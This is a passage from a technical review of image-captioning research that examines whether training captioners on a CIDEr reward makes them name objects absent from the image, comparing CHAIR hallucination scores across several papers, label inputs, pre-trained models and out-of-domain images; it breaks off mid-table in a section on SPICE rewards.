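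Other groups' versions of the region-based captioner also score differently. With self-critical training, its CHAIRs is 10.4 in the 2018 table, 11.9 in *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) and 13.7 in *Deconfounded Image Captioning* (Yang, Zhang and Cai, 2020). That 3.3-point spread is larger than the 2.1-point gap between the two kinds of training in 2018, so comparing a self-critical captioner from one paper with a cross-entropy captioner from another is useless for this question. Comparisons within a paper are more reliable. *Let there be a clock on the beach* also includes a cross-entropy version, which scores 10.1, so the rise there is 1.8 points, close to the 2018 rise.

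It is harder to say whether the result extends to captioners in general. The average change across the five designs is a rise of 1.5 points, mostly because of TopDown. If the five were a random sample of possible designs, the standard error of that average would be 1.1 points, too large to rule out an average effect of zero.

### The beam changes the answer for one captioner

Rohrbach and colleagues also varied the beam size. A beam of five gave all the cross-entropy captioners better CHAIR scores than smaller beams did, but it sometimes gave the self-critical ones worse scores. Their example is the self-critical version of Att2In, which had a CHAIRs of 12.2 with a beam of five and 10.8 with greedy decoding.

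The cross-entropy Att2In also scored 10.8, but it used the wide beam, and with greedy decoding it must have scored worse. If both versions had used greedy decoding, the self-critical Att2In would therefore have scored better on CHAIRs, and the table would show two rises instead of three. The outcome on CHAIRi is less certain, because the self-critical version scored 8.1 with greedy decoding and the cross-entropy version scored 7.9 with the beam.

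Self-critical training tunes the captioner for greedy decoding, and in experiments by Rennie and colleagues, beam search then added almost nothing to CIDEr. A developer who keeps the wide beam out of habit may therefore get captions that name more objects that aren't in the picture, with little benefit to the score.

Beam search is unlikely to explain the whole effect. *Let there be a clock on the beach* used greedy decoding for both versions of the region-based captioner and still found a rise in hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues do not report a greedy-decoding result for TopDown, which had the largest rise.

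### A captioner trained to pass for human

The 2018 paper includes one more pair, in which the second version was trained against another network rather than on a metric. In *Speaking the Same Language* (2017), Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues paired the captioner with a discriminator, a network that receives a photograph with a set of five captions and learns to tell human sets from generated ones. The captioner learns to produce sets that the discriminator classifies as human. Shetty and colleagues also trained the discriminator to reject human captions written for a different photograph, so that fluent sentences alone would not be enough.

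| Version | CIDEr | SPICE | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100.4 | 18.7 | 10.7 | 7.7 |
| Adversarial | 79.3 | 16.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |

CIDEr fell by a fifth while the captions named unsupported objects less often, and the change in CHAIRs is more than four standard errors. Judges who saw Shetty and colleagues' captions for 482 photographs did not find the adversarial versions worse, preferring them for 36.9% of the photographs and the cross-entropy versions for 34.8%. The adversarial captioner used about twice as many different words, and rarer phrasings match the references less often, which lowers CIDEr whether or not the caption is true.

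Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that naming an object missing from the photograph gives the discriminator a strong hint that no human wrote the caption. Because the discriminator has access to the image, training against it would discourage the captioner from naming such objects in a way that CIDEr does not.

Part of the fall may have happened because the adversarial captioner names fewer of the 80 objects that CHAIR counts. Its SPICE score for objects alone dropped from 0.345 to 0.318. It may also use words missing from CHAIR's list of synonyms. But CHAIRi fell too, so a smaller share of the objects it did name were wrong.

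Both versions have low hallucination rates for captioners with such modest CIDEr scores. Rohrbach and colleagues point to the versions' stronger image network, ResNet-152. Shetty and colleagues also gave both versions the output of a detector for the same 80 COCO categories, which probably helped. Because both versions had these advantages, neither can explain the difference between them.

### Which objects, and where they come from

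Furniture, especially the dining table, makes up 20% to 50% of the unsupported objects, depending on the captioner. Outdoor objects, sports equipment and kitchenware are also common. The adversarial captioner's most frequent unsupported object is a person. Objects that are in the picture can lead captioners to add ones that aren't. For example, they tend to add a laptop to a photograph of a cat and a chair to one of a dog. Most of the additions suit the scene, such as a surfboard on a beach, though TopDown and Neural Baby Talk both add a bed to the same photograph of a bathroom. Rohrbach and colleagues do not break these figures down by training method, so the figures cannot show which objects self-critical training added.

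Unsupported objects tend to come late in the sentence, so the earlier words may prompt them. To test this, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two helper models. One predicts the objects from the image features alone, and the other predicts the next word from the previous words alone. An error has high image consistency if the first model gives the object a high probability, and high language consistency if the second ranks the object's name near the top of its predictions.

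Their example is the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", for a picture with no fork. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The language model ranked "fork" as the most likely next word after "broccoli and a", and the captioner used it.

Rohrbach and colleagues then removed parts of TopDown in stages and measured each version. When they replaced the weighting of locations with a plain average, CHAIRs rose from 10.8 to 14.2. When they removed the grid and supplied only a precomputed average, it rose to 25.7. Most of the benefit therefore came from having features for separate locations rather than from weighting them. The more unsupported objects a version named, the less its errors agreed with the image model and the more they agreed with the language model. FC's errors changed similarly during training, resembling the language model's at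 first and the image model's later.

This is good evidence that captioners rely on learned word patterns when they get little information from the image. It is only indirect evidence about CIDEr, because the comparison is between captioner designs, not between a cross-entropy captioner and its self-critical version.

*More Grounded Image Captioning by Distilling Image-Text Matching Model* (2020) comes closer to that test. It uses Flickr30k Entities, a set of photographs with boxes marking the objects named in their captions, to check whether a region-based TopDown captioner gives most weight to the right region when it writes an object's name. Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score from 57.1 to 67.1, but among the object words that the captioner got right, the score for locating the object fell from 14.7 to 10.7. The decline was smaller in versions that had learned which regions to weight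 from a separate image-text matching model, and one of the two location measures rose slightly. The paper attributes the loss to CIDEr, which rewards matching phrases whether or not the words correspond to the image. This suggests that reward training makes the words depend less on the relevant part of the picture. It does not show that the captioner names more absent objects, because a captioner can give most weight to the wrong region and still name an object that is in the picture.

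### The missing measure of coverage

Rohrbach and colleagues hypothesise that CIDEr does not penalise unsupported objects enough, so CIDEr scores and unsupported objects rise together. This agrees with the low break-even points worked out above, but if it were the whole explanation, unsupported objects would rise for every captioner. They did not rise for FC and LRCN, the two captioners that receive only an averaged summary of the image and that had the most unsupported objects to begin with. Perhaps many of their guesses were wrong too often to raise the score even under CIDEr, so training removed some while adding others. With only two such captioners, this remains a conjecture.

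The 2018 tables also do not show how many objects the captions name or miss. This matters because a captioner that names more objects will usually name more absent ones too, even if its accuracy per object stays the same. Rohrbach and colleagues call for metrics that include missed objects.

Dividing CHAIRs by CHAIRi gives a rough estimate of the number of objects named per caption, if captions with an unsupported object usually have just one. For TopDown, the estimate rises from 1.38 before self-critical training to 1.55 after, an increase of 12%. It rises by 7% for TopDown-BB, 6% for Att2In and 2% for FC, and falls by 2% for LRCN. TopDown, TopDown-BB and Att2In, which seem to name noticeably more objects after the training, are also the three captioners whose CHAIRs rose.

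TopDown named about 17 more objects per 100 captions, of which 12 were real and five were unsupported. Naming more objects at the old error rate would have raised CHAIRs only from 8.4 to about 9.4, so most of the rise to 13.6 came from a higher error rate. Att2In's rise was much smaller, and naming more objects at the old error rate would have produced about half of it.

Captions also seem to have named more real objects in experiments by Anderson, He and colleagues. When they trained their captioners on CIDEr, the SPICE score for objects alone rose from 37.1 to 39.1 for the region-based version and from 35.4 to 37.0 for the grid-based one. These are F-scores against the reference captions, so the gains could reflect better precision, better recall or both.

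Luo and colleagues found that captioners trained on CIDEr, like those trained with cross-entropy, tend to "play it safe". In their example, a captioner gave the same description, of a large airplane flying in the sky, to a photograph of a jet taking off from a runway and another of a jet above the clouds. Both photographs support everything in the caption, but it leaves out the runway in the first.

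## Captioners that are told which objects are present

Self-critical training affected the captioners of 2018 in different ways, perhaps because some recognised more of what was in the image than others. One way to test this is to give a captioner a list of the objects in the photograph and see whether the training still makes it name absent ones, as Biten, Gomez and Karatzas did in *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2022).

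They used two captioners, UpDown and AoA (Attention on Attention). UpDown is the region-based design called TopDown-BB in the 2018 comparison. AoA is a variant of the transformer, a network that compares every region of the image with every other. AoA adds a step that checks how relevant the result of each comparison is.

### Labels as extra input

Both captioners normally receive only the visual features of each region, as a list of vectors, $v_1, \dots, v_n$. Biten and colleagues turned the name of each object into a word vector, $l$, and added these vectors to the list:

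$$\{v_1, \dots, v_n\} \;\to\; \{v_1, \dots, v_n, l_1, \dots, l_i\}.$$

The captioner then weights the labels together with the regions at every word. It does not have to follow the labels, so it can still name an object that is not on the list.

Biten and colleagues trained their captioners only on correct labels, taken from COCO's human annotations, so the captioners had no chance to learn that a label can be wrong. At test time, the labels came from a detector, which makes mistakes. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Dependent Multi-Task Learning with Causal Intervention for Image Captioning*, describe this mismatch in a captioner that predicts object categories before it writes the caption. They addressed it by continuing the training on predicted categories.

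The table gives the cross-entropy result first and the self-critical result second. All the captions come from greedy decoding on the Karpathy test split.

| Captioner | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 7.7 |
| UpDown with labels | 112.7 → 124.7 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.1 → 3.7 |
| AoA | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1 → 9.6 | 6.2 → 6.1 |
| AoA with labels | 110.0 → 119.6 | 7.1 → 7.8 | 4.4 → 4.8 |

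The labels affected CHAIRs more than the choice of training did. They lowered UpDown's score by 3.7 points under cross-entropy training and 6.0 points under self-critical training, and lowered AoA's by about two points under either. Some of this reduction is specific to CHAIR, because the training labels cover the same 80 categories that it counts.

Labels also reversed the effect of self-critical training on UpDown, whose score fell from 6.4 to 5.9 with them but rose by 1.8 points without them. The fall is within sampling error, but the difference between the two changes is nearly three standard errors. Dividing CHAIRs by CHAIRi, as before, suggests that UpDown with labels named about 2% more objects per caption after self-critical training, so the fall did not come from naming fewer objects.

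AoA shows no such reversal. Its CHAIRs rose by 0.5 points without labels and by 0.7 with them, and sampling error could account for either rise. Without labels, AoA seems to have named about 7% more objects after training, with a slightly lower error rate per object. Its small rise in CHAIRs therefore came from naming more objects, while most of UpDown's came from a higher error rate.

### Why a list could change the direction

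The UpDown results fit the idea that self-critical training teaches a captioner to use reliable knowledge about objects where it has it and to guess where it does not. If a bench has a 30% chance of matching the reference captions, that is above the break-even probability in the earlier examples, so naming it raises the expected reward. A good list of labels leaves fewer uncertain cases like this. The chance might rise to 70% if the bench is on the list and fall to 3% if it is missing, and at 3% naming it lowers the expected reward.

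This explanation assumes that a captioner's word probabilities carry some information about whether an object is in the image. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) supports this. In four captioners, including UpDown, objects predicted with more uncertainty were more often absent from the image. The pattern also held for actions, and the share of UpDown's action words that were wrong rose from zero at the lowest of six uncertainty levels to 26% at the highest. The study did not compare the two kinds of training, so it cannot show that a reward makes captioners name objects on weaker evidence.

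Biten and colleagues also tested how much UpDown depended on each input by blanking out either the labels or the visual features at test time. The version trained with labels had a CHAIRs of 9.2 without the labels and 35.8 without the visual features, so it was using the labels to correct what it got from the image and could not write captions from the labels alone. They give only one set of results for this test, which leaves open whether self-critical training made the captioner rely more on the labels.

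### Swapping objects to break habitual pairings

A list of labels helps less if the captioner has learned that surfboards go with beaches and mentions one even when it isn't on the list. Biten and colleagues tried to weaken such associations by changing the training captions. Their program replaced an object in both the caption and the list of labels but left the image features unchanged, so the captioner could predict the new object only by using the labels. For example, "a person is playing with a dog" became "a fork is playing with a dog", and "person" became "fork" in the labels.

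The program first removed the adjectives attached to objects, since "small black" suits a cat better than an elephant. It then chose the replacement in one of three ways:

- Uniform sampling gives each of the 80 categories the same chance.
- Inverse sampling favours objects that seldom appear with the one that stays in the caption. If dogs appear with people 900 times in the data and with forks three times, a fork is 300 times as likely to be the replacement as a person.
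- Co-occurrence updating starts from the same counts but revises them after every swap. Putting a fork in place of a person beside a dog adds one to the count for dogs and forks and subtracts one from the count for dogs and people. The program therefore does not keep producing the same odd pairs until they become a new habit.

During this training, the captioner was given either the original caption or the altered one, chosen at random with equal probability. The paper's title comes from a photograph of a clock on a beach. Without labels, UpDown wrongly described the man in the picture as having a surfboard, and AoA wrongly described him as having a frisbee. With labels and co-occurrence updating, UpDown described him as standing near the ocean, and AoA mentioned the clock.

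Removing the adjectives mattered only for co-occurrence updating, where it lowered UpDown's CHAIRs from 6.5 to 5.9. Biten and colleagues suspect that if the adjectives stay in, "cute little boy" turns into "cute little broccoli" and then "cute little clock", and the captioner learns to link the adjectives with the new objects.

### Perfect labels

Biten and colleagues repeated the test with COCO's own labels instead of the detector's, to separate the detector's mistakes from the captioner's. CHAIR counts every labelled object as present, so any unsupported object in this test is one the captioner named even though it was not on the correct list it was given. The table shows CHAIRs before and after self-critical training.

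| Training captions | UpDown, detector's labels | UpDown, perfect labels | AoA, detector's labels | AoA, perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.5 → 3.5 | 7.1 → 7.8 | 4.4 → 4.3 |
| Uniform sampling | 6.3 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 3.7 | 6.2 → 7.3 | 2.7 → 3.9 |
| Inverse sampling | 6.2 → 5.9 | 3.9 → 3.9 | 6.5 → 7.5 | 3.1 → 3.9 |
| Co-occurrence updating | 5.9 → 5.8 | 3.6 → 3.5 | 6.2 → 7.0 | 2.7 → 3.7 |

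The top row supports the idea that reliable knowledge is what matters. With perfect labels, UpDown's fall grows to a full point, which is outside sampling error, and AoA's rise disappears. AoA's rise with the detector's labels may therefore have occurred because self-critical training on correct labels made it follow the list more closely, and so copy more of the detector's mistakes.

The other AoA rows are evidence against the simple form of the idea. With perfect labels and altered captions, AoA's CHAIRs rose by 0.8 to 1.2 points under self-critical training, and all three rises are more than two standard errors. The detector's mistakes cannot explain these rises, because the labels were correct. The captioners used the labels well after cross-entropy training, but less well after training on CIDEr.

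Self-critical training seems to have undone much of the benefit of the swaps. With perfect labels, swapping lowered AoA's CHAIRs by 1.3 to 1.7 points under cross-entropy training but by only 0.4 to 0.6 under self-critical training, and UpDown no longer benefited. Across the eight versions with perfect labels, scores ranged from 2.7 to 4.5 after cross-entropy training and from 3.5 to 4.3 after self-critical training. Every version that scored 3.1 or below after cross-entropy training got worse with self-critical training, and none of the others did.

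The break-even argument is consistent with this pattern, since a captioner that names too few uncertain objects to maximise the reward can raise its score by naming more of them. But the gap between UpDown and AoA widened in the results with the detector's labels, and it should have narrowed there too if the reward pulled captioners towards a common level.

AoA's self-critical training may also not have worked properly with labels. Adding them lowered its CIDEr from 127.2 to 119.6, and supplying perfect labels at test time raised it only to 121.3. Correct extra information should not leave a captioner six points lower on the score it is trained to maximise. Perhaps the settings did not suit the longer input, or AoA's design handles a mixture of regions and words badly. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* (2020) advises against feeding additional features into captioners like AoA at an early stage,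 partly because self-attention, which compares every input with every other, reinforces the correlations that the extra features are supposed to remove. The AoA rows are therefore weaker evidence than the UpDown rows, which leaves UpDown as the only captioner in which the labels clearly changed the direction of the effect.

### The general claim and the rows behind it

Biten and colleagues conclude that self-critical training improves captioning scores but makes captioners hallucinate more. They cite five rows of their main table, some of which come from the 2018 comparison. CHAIRs rises in two of the five, their own UpDown and AoA without labels. It stays level for LRCN and falls for FC, and the table has no self-critical result for the fifth, Neural Baby Talk. The citation omits two 2018 rows in which CHAIRs does rise, Att2In and the region-based UpDown, so some of the row numbers may be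 mistakes. The published version has the same list.

Across the 14 pairs in the full table, CHAIRs rises in eight, falls in five and stays level in one. Four of the five falls come from UpDown with labels and four of the eight rises from AoA with labels, so these totals are weak evidence about captioners in general. CHAIRs rises in four of the six pairs without labels. The claim is a fair description of captioners that weight parts of the image and are not given a list of objects, but it does not hold for UpDown with labels.

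The same table could also mislead readers looking for further comparisons. Its cross-entropy columns include a captioner from *Deconfounded Image Captioning*, with a CHAIRs of 10.2, that Yang, Zhang and Cai trained for 35 passes with cross-entropy and then for another 65 with CIDEr-D as the reward. They also include two captioners from *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* whose CIDEr scores of about 131 suggest reward training.

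### Other attempts to tie words to the image

Those two papers show that better visual information can help captioners trained on a reward name fewer unsupported objects. *Visual Commonsense R-CNN* trained a network to predict which objects surround a given one, while correcting for how often they appear together, and added the network's features to the captioner's usual ones. CHAIRs fell from 12.8 to 10.3 for UpDown and from 12.6 to 8.8 for a simplified AoA. For one photograph, the captioner described a cat "sitting on a bed" with the ordinary features and a cat on a green blanket with the new ones. Of the training captions that mention a cat, 6.7% also mention a bed and only 1.4% mention a blanket.

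In *Deconfounded Image Captioning*, CHAIRs fell from 13.7 to 11.2 when the captioner could use word vectors for the 80 COCO categories, and to 10.2 in the full version, which also used a database of everyday facts. CIDEr rose at the same time. Neither paper reports CHAIR results for the same captioners after cross-entropy training alone, so their results don't show whether the better information changed the effect of the reward.

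*Consensus Graph Representation Learning for Better Grounded Image Captioning* (2021), by contrast, reports CHAIR results only for captioners trained without a CIDEr reward. On Flickr30k Entities, its method of aligning the objects and relations in an image with those in the captions lowered CHAIRi from 43.7% to 34.7% and raised object recall from 54.1% to 64.4%. The image-text matching experiment described earlier compared both kinds of training, but its evidence was about locating objects rather than naming absent ones.

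The swapping method has since given mixed results. In *See or Guess*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to two newer captioners, ClipCap and BLIP, and tested them on images in which a black mask hid an object. CHAIRs rose for ClipCap, from 64.1 to 64.6 on COCO and from 20.5 to 21.2 on Flickr30k Entities. It fell for BLIP, from 33.7 to 33.1 on COCO and from 12.1 to 10.6 on Flickr30k Entities. They used no CIDEr reward, so they repeated the swapping but not the comparison between losses.

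Large vision-language models combine an image network with a general language model. Training them to locate objects does not give them a list of labels to use when captioning, and it has not had the effect that such a list had on UpDown. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) added training tasks that link phrases to regions of the image. In a model built on Llama 3, CHAIRi was 4.4% without these tasks, 4.1% or 4.4% with one of them, and 5.3% with both. Coverage stayed between 57% and 59%.

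Checking each object with a detector as the model writes would come closer to that. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) considered this but found it too slow, mainly because the model has to generate alternative sentences, and moved the correction into training instead.

*CCCaption* (2026) offers the nearest recent parallel to the original question. CapRL 3B, a captioner trained by reinforcement learning without a reward for correctness, scored 1.3% worse on a hallucination test than the model it started from. CCCaption-2B, whose reward included a check of its statements against the image, scored 0.5% better than its own starting model. Both differences are small, and the two captioners started from different models, so the correctness check may not be the only reason one score fell and the other rose.

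## Pre-trained captioners on familiar and unfamiliar images

Pre-training, like a list of labels, can give a captioner better knowledge of objects. A pre-trained captioner learns from millions of images paired with text, much of it from the web, before it learns from COCO's captions. If reliable knowledge keeps self-critical training from adding unsupported objects to captions, that training should do less harm to pre-trained captioners, at least on images of familiar things.

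*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares four pre-trained captioners before and after training to maximise CIDEr. OSCAR and the two sizes of VinVL were pre-trained on 6.5 million image-text pairs, and their visual input is a set of image regions picked out by an object detector. OFA, which also handles many other vision and language tasks, was pre-trained on 21 million pairs and on unpaired images and text.

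### Small changes on COCO

The table gives the cross-entropy result and then the self-critical result on the Karpathy test split. The last column uses the same standard error as the 2018 comparison.

| Captioner | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Change in CHAIRs ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR Base | 117.6 → 134.2 | 13.0 → 13.5 | 7.1 → 7.2 | +0.7 |
| VinVL Base | 129.3 → 140.4 | 10.0 → 10.9 | 5.3 → 5.7 | +1.5 |
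| VinVL Large | 130.8 → 140.9 | 10.5 → 10.6 | 5.5 → 5.6 | +0.2 |
| OFA Large | 140.5 → 149.5 | 8.9 → 8.1 | 4.7 → 4.2 | −1.4 |

CIDEr rose by 9 to 17 points, while every change in CHAIRs was within sampling error. CHAIRs rose by 0.2 points on average, with a standard error of 0.3, so the results are consistent with a rise of up to about 0.8 points, but not with one close to the 5.2 points that Rohrbach and colleagues found for TopDown. The number of objects per caption, again estimated from the ratio of the two CHAIR scores, changed by 2% or less.

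A paired test might find more significant differences. If slightly more than half of the affected photographs were the same in both versions, the rise for VinVL Base and the fall for OFA would both be statistically significant.

Dai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that self-critical training makes captions less faithful. Their COCO example is VinVL Base, which had the largest rise of the four. They also say that the training does less harm to pre-trained captioners, and that very good pre-training, as in OFA, reduces the harm. This milder claim fits the table better.

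The two versions of a captioner may differ in more than the loss. Dai and colleagues used the developers' published models and settings, except for OSCAR, which they trained on COCO themselves because the published model was broken. As in the 2018 comparison, the self-critical versions probably also had more training.

### Other comparisons on COCO

Few other papers report CHAIR for the same captioner before and after training on CIDEr. Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, retrained OFA Large and collected earlier results for comparison. Their table includes COS-Net, from *Comprehending and Ordering Semantics for Image Captioning* (2022), and CIIC, from *Show Deconfound and Tell* (2022), which are both newer than the captioners in the 2018 comparison.

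| Captioner | CIDEr | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFA Large, retrained | 140.7 → 145.0 | 3.1 → 3.1 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| COS-Net | 127.4 → 141.1 | 4.7 → 6.8 | 3.2 → 4.2 |
| CIIC | 119.0 → 133.1 | 5.3 → 7.7 | 3.6 → 4.5 |

OFA again shows no rise, while the rises for COS-Net and CIIC are more than four standard errors. A second version of CIIC, with simpler word vectors, rose from 5.6 to 8.2. *Show Deconfound and Tell* attributes the rise to self-critical training, but that stage also doubled CIIC's total training, adding 30 passes through the data with the reward to the 30 already done with cross-entropy. COS-Net had 30 passes with cross-entropy and then 50 with the reward.

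Neither COS-Net nor CIIC was pre-trained to write captions on a large collection of image-text pairs. COS-Net uses image features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with texts on 400 million pairs, but it was trained to write captions only on COCO. Good image features were therefore not enough to prevent the rise in CHAIRs. If pre-training kept CHAIRs level in the other captioners, it may have done so by training them to describe many kinds of image. This is a conjecture, since the captioners differ in many other ways. The size of the CIDEr gain doesn't explain the difference, because OSCAR gained more CIDEr than COS-Net, yet OSCAR's CHAIRs rose by only half a point.

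After cross-entropy training, OFA has a CHAIRs of 8.9 in one paper and 3.1 in the other, though its CIDEr is almost the same in both. The captions can hardly differ that much in quality, so the two teams probably counted objects differently. Neither team found a rise in CHAIRs by its own count.

Petryk and colleagues also trained a second network to estimate whether each object word in a caption was right. They used it to skip captions with doubtful objects and take the next candidate from the beam search. This lowered OFA's CHAIRs to 2.0 after cross-entropy training and to 2.3 after self-critical training, but it also lowered CIDEr by one or two points. The second network took OFA's internal features as input, so those features evidently still contained information about doubtful objects after self-critical training.

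Developers still train pre-trained models to maximise CIDEr. *Pretrained Image-Text Models are Secretly Video Captioners* (2025) did so with video captioners built on the language models Flan-T5 and Vicuna. It describes this training as aligning captions with human preference, and its evidence is higher CIDEr scores on validation data.

### Images of unfamiliar objects

All these captioners were trained to maximise CIDEr on COCO, so the COCO results show how they perform on familiar kinds of image. For a harder test, Dai and colleagues ran them without further training on NoCaps, a set of captioned photographs from the Open Images collection. Its out-of-domain images show objects that are absent from COCO's caption training data.

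CHAIR's list of 80 COCO categories is of little use for such images, so Dai and colleagues built a new one from Open Images, which has 600 object classes arranged in a hierarchy. They mapped the narrow classes to broader ones, so confusing two narrow classes within the same broad one doesn't count as an error. The new list has 139 categories, made up of every class that has subclasses and every class that has neither a subclass nor a class above it. The rates are not comparable with those on COCO, because both the list and the labels are different, but the two versions of a captioner were scored in the same way.

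| Captioner | CIDEr | SPICE | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | 83.1 → 87.5 | 10.8 → 11.7 | 21.2 → 32.1 | 12.1 → 17.4 |
| OFA Large | 103.2 → 113.1 | 13.3 → 15.2 | 10.2 → 12.4 | 6.4 → 7.1 |

About one in five of VinVL's captions named an unsupported object before training on CIDEr, and nearly one in three did afterwards. CIDEr and SPICE scores both rose, so a developer choosing between the two versions by either score would have picked the one that named absent objects more often.

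The NoCaps validation set has 4,500 images, 914 of them out-of-domain. With 914 images, the standard error of the change is 2.1 points for VinVL and 1.5 for OFA. VinVL's rise of 10.9 points is more than five standard errors, with a plausible range of about 7 to 15 points. This rise would be outside sampling error even with 125 images. OFA's rise of 2.2 points is within sampling error, with a range of about −1 to 5, although a paired test could again change that.

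The change out of domain is larger than the change on COCO by 10.0 points for VinVL (4.7 standard errors) and 3.0 points for OFA (1.9 standard errors). So the evidence that self-critical training does more harm on unfamiliar images is strong for VinVL and suggestive for OFA. Dai and colleagues tested no other captioner on NoCaps both with and without self-critical training. They also tested BLIP, which learned from 129 million image-text pairs, but only with cross-entropy training.

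VinVL's object detector may make it unusually prone to naming absent objects. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues attached different image networks to the same text decoder. CIDEr scores on COCO were nearly equal with features from the kind of detector VinVL uses (115.9) and features from a large CLIP network (115.8). On the out-of-domain images, CHAIRs was 41.1 with the detector's features and 36.6 with CLIP's. Dai and colleagues suggest that a captioner that receives only the detected objects has little context for correcting the detector's mistakes.

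### Riskier detail, or habits from COCO

One NoCaps photograph shows a green garbage can with an orange face on it. VinVL's caption mentioned "a face painted on it" before training on CIDEr and "a picture of a dog" afterwards. For a dresser with something on top, OFA's caption changed from "a bunch of drawers" to a chest of drawers with a mirror, although there is no mirror in the picture. Dai and colleagues think that self-critical training makes captioners include riskier details, and that these are less often correct when the captioner is uncertain about what the image shows. This agrees with the earlier evidence that the effect of the training depends on how well a captioner recognises objects.

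They also speculate that the reward favours phrases close to the human captions "in the vision-language representation space". CIDEr compares only words, so it has no such space.

A more detailed caption could name more objects or name them more specifically. The ratio of the two CHAIR scores suggests that, on the out-of-domain images, VinVL named about 5% more objects per caption after the training and OFA about 10% more. At the error rates from before the training, the extra objects would have raised CHAIRs by about one point for each model, which is nearly half of OFA's rise but only a tenth of VinVL's. If riskier detail explains VinVL's result, it must mostly have been specific nouns replacing vague or safer ones, as with the dog.

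The break-even argument gives another reason why the scores could rise at the same time. VinVL's SPICE score on these images was only 0.108 before the training, and at that level an extra guess raises the expected score if it has more than about a 5% chance of matching. But the captioner could not learn which guesses raise the score on such images because, as *Paraphrasing Is All You Need for Novel Object Captioning* (2022) points out, CIDEr cannot serve as a reward for images without reference captions. Self-critical training on COCO can teach a captioner when a guess about a bench or a cup tends to match, but what it learns may be wrong for an accordion.

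The reward may also fit the captioner to COCO's usual objects and phrasing, whether or not the captioner takes more risks. *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that captioners trained by reinforcement learning have a limited vocabulary, and that CIDEr and SPICE fell when its method made them use more rare words. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) likewise describes a bias towards the "average" description of the training set. An unfamiliar object often needs a rare word, so a captioner that avoids rare words may name a common object instead.

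In another example from Dai and colleagues, VinVL described a photograph of a small muffin as "A close up of a dessert on a plate" before training on CIDEr and "A group of desserts on a plate on a table" afterwards. "A group of" and "on a table" are stock phrases that suit many COCO images. Both also appear in its caption after CIDEr training for a photograph of cocktails.

The scores give this explanation mixed support. If the training had mainly replaced correct rare names with common wrong ones, CIDEr should have fallen on NoCaps, but it rose for both captioners. However, VinVL's CIDEr rose by 9% on COCO and only 5% on the out-of-domain images, while OFA's rose by 6% on COCO and 10% on the out-of-domain images. More of what VinVL learned from the reward seems specific to COCO, and its rise in unsupported objects was much larger than OFA's.

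The extra training on COCO may also have made the captioner lose some of what it learned in pre-training, regardless of the reward. Dai and colleagues' experiments show how much that knowledge matters for unfamiliar images. They built a captioner from a CLIP image network and a text decoder, and trained it with cross-entropy on COCO, either directly or after pre-training on another set of captions.

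| Captions used before COCO | CHAIRs on COCO | CHAIRs on out-of-domain images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 33.5 |
| Visual Genome | 9.8 | 13.9 |
| CC3M, about three million web images | 10.9 | 14.5 |

Pre-training on other captions cut the hallucination rate on out-of-domain images by more than half but made little difference on COCO. Losing the benefit of pre-training would therefore raise the rate mainly on unfamiliar images, which is where VinVL got worse. After self-critical training, VinVL's rate on these images was 32.1, close to that of the captioner without pre-training, though the two have different designs. VinVL must have kept some of the benefit, since its CIDEr on these images was 87.5, compared with 59.8 for the other captioner.

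Dai and colleagues did not run two experiments that could separate these explanations. One would give the cross-entropy version the same number of extra passes through COCO, to see whether longer training alone raises the out-of-domain rate. The other would compute the CIDEr reward on captioned images of a much wider range of objects. If the out-of-domain rate then no longer rose, the narrow range of training images would be more to blame than CIDEr itself.

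## SPICE as the reward, alone and combined with CIDEr

The comparisons so far all used CIDEr as the reward. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Optimization of image description metrics using policy gradient methods*, also tested SPICE. They trained a captioner with cross-entropy, then continued training it with one of three rewards: a mixture of CIDEr, METEOR, BLEU and ROUGE, which all compare wording; SPICE alone; or SPIDEr, their name for an equally weighted combination of SPICE and CIDEr.

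Their captioner, Show and Tell, receives one summary of the photograph before it writes the first word and gets no more information about the image after that. The FC model in the 2018 comparison works the same way, and its CHAIRs score fell slightly after training on CIDEr. Results for this design may not carry over to captioners that weight regions of the image.

### Scoring a word by finishing the sentence

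Self-critical training gives every word in a sampled caption the same reward. Liu and colleagues estimated a separate value for each word. They kept the caption up to and including that word, let the captioner finish the sentence $K$ times at random, and averaged the scores of the finished captions:

$$Q(w_{1:t-1}, w_t) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r\left(w_{1:t-1},\, w_t,\, w^{(k)}_{t+1:T}\right).$$

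Here $w_{1:t-1}$ is the caption so far, $w_t$ is the word being scored, $w^{(k)}_{t+1:T}$ is the $k$-th random ending and $r$ is the reward. A small second network predicts the final score from the caption so far, and training subtracts that prediction from the word's value. Suppose the caption so far is "a man at a table with a" and the predicted score is 0.9. If three endings that begin with "book" score 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9, the value of "book" is their average, 1.1. This is above 0.9, so training makes "book" more likely. If the endings that begin with "laptop" average 0.6, training makes "laptop" less likely, even when the rest of the caption is good.

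This method should be better than self-critical training at separating an unsupported bench from the matching words around it. But the values still come from the reference captions, so the captioner still has an incentive to guess.

### SPIDEr against the mixture

The table gives results from the COCO server. For the last column, Liu and colleagues added the output of an image tagger, which estimates the probability that each of 3,713 labels applies to the photograph.

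| Training | CIDEr-D | METEOR | BLEU-4 | CIDEr-D with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.947 | 0.251 | 0.294 | 0.949 |
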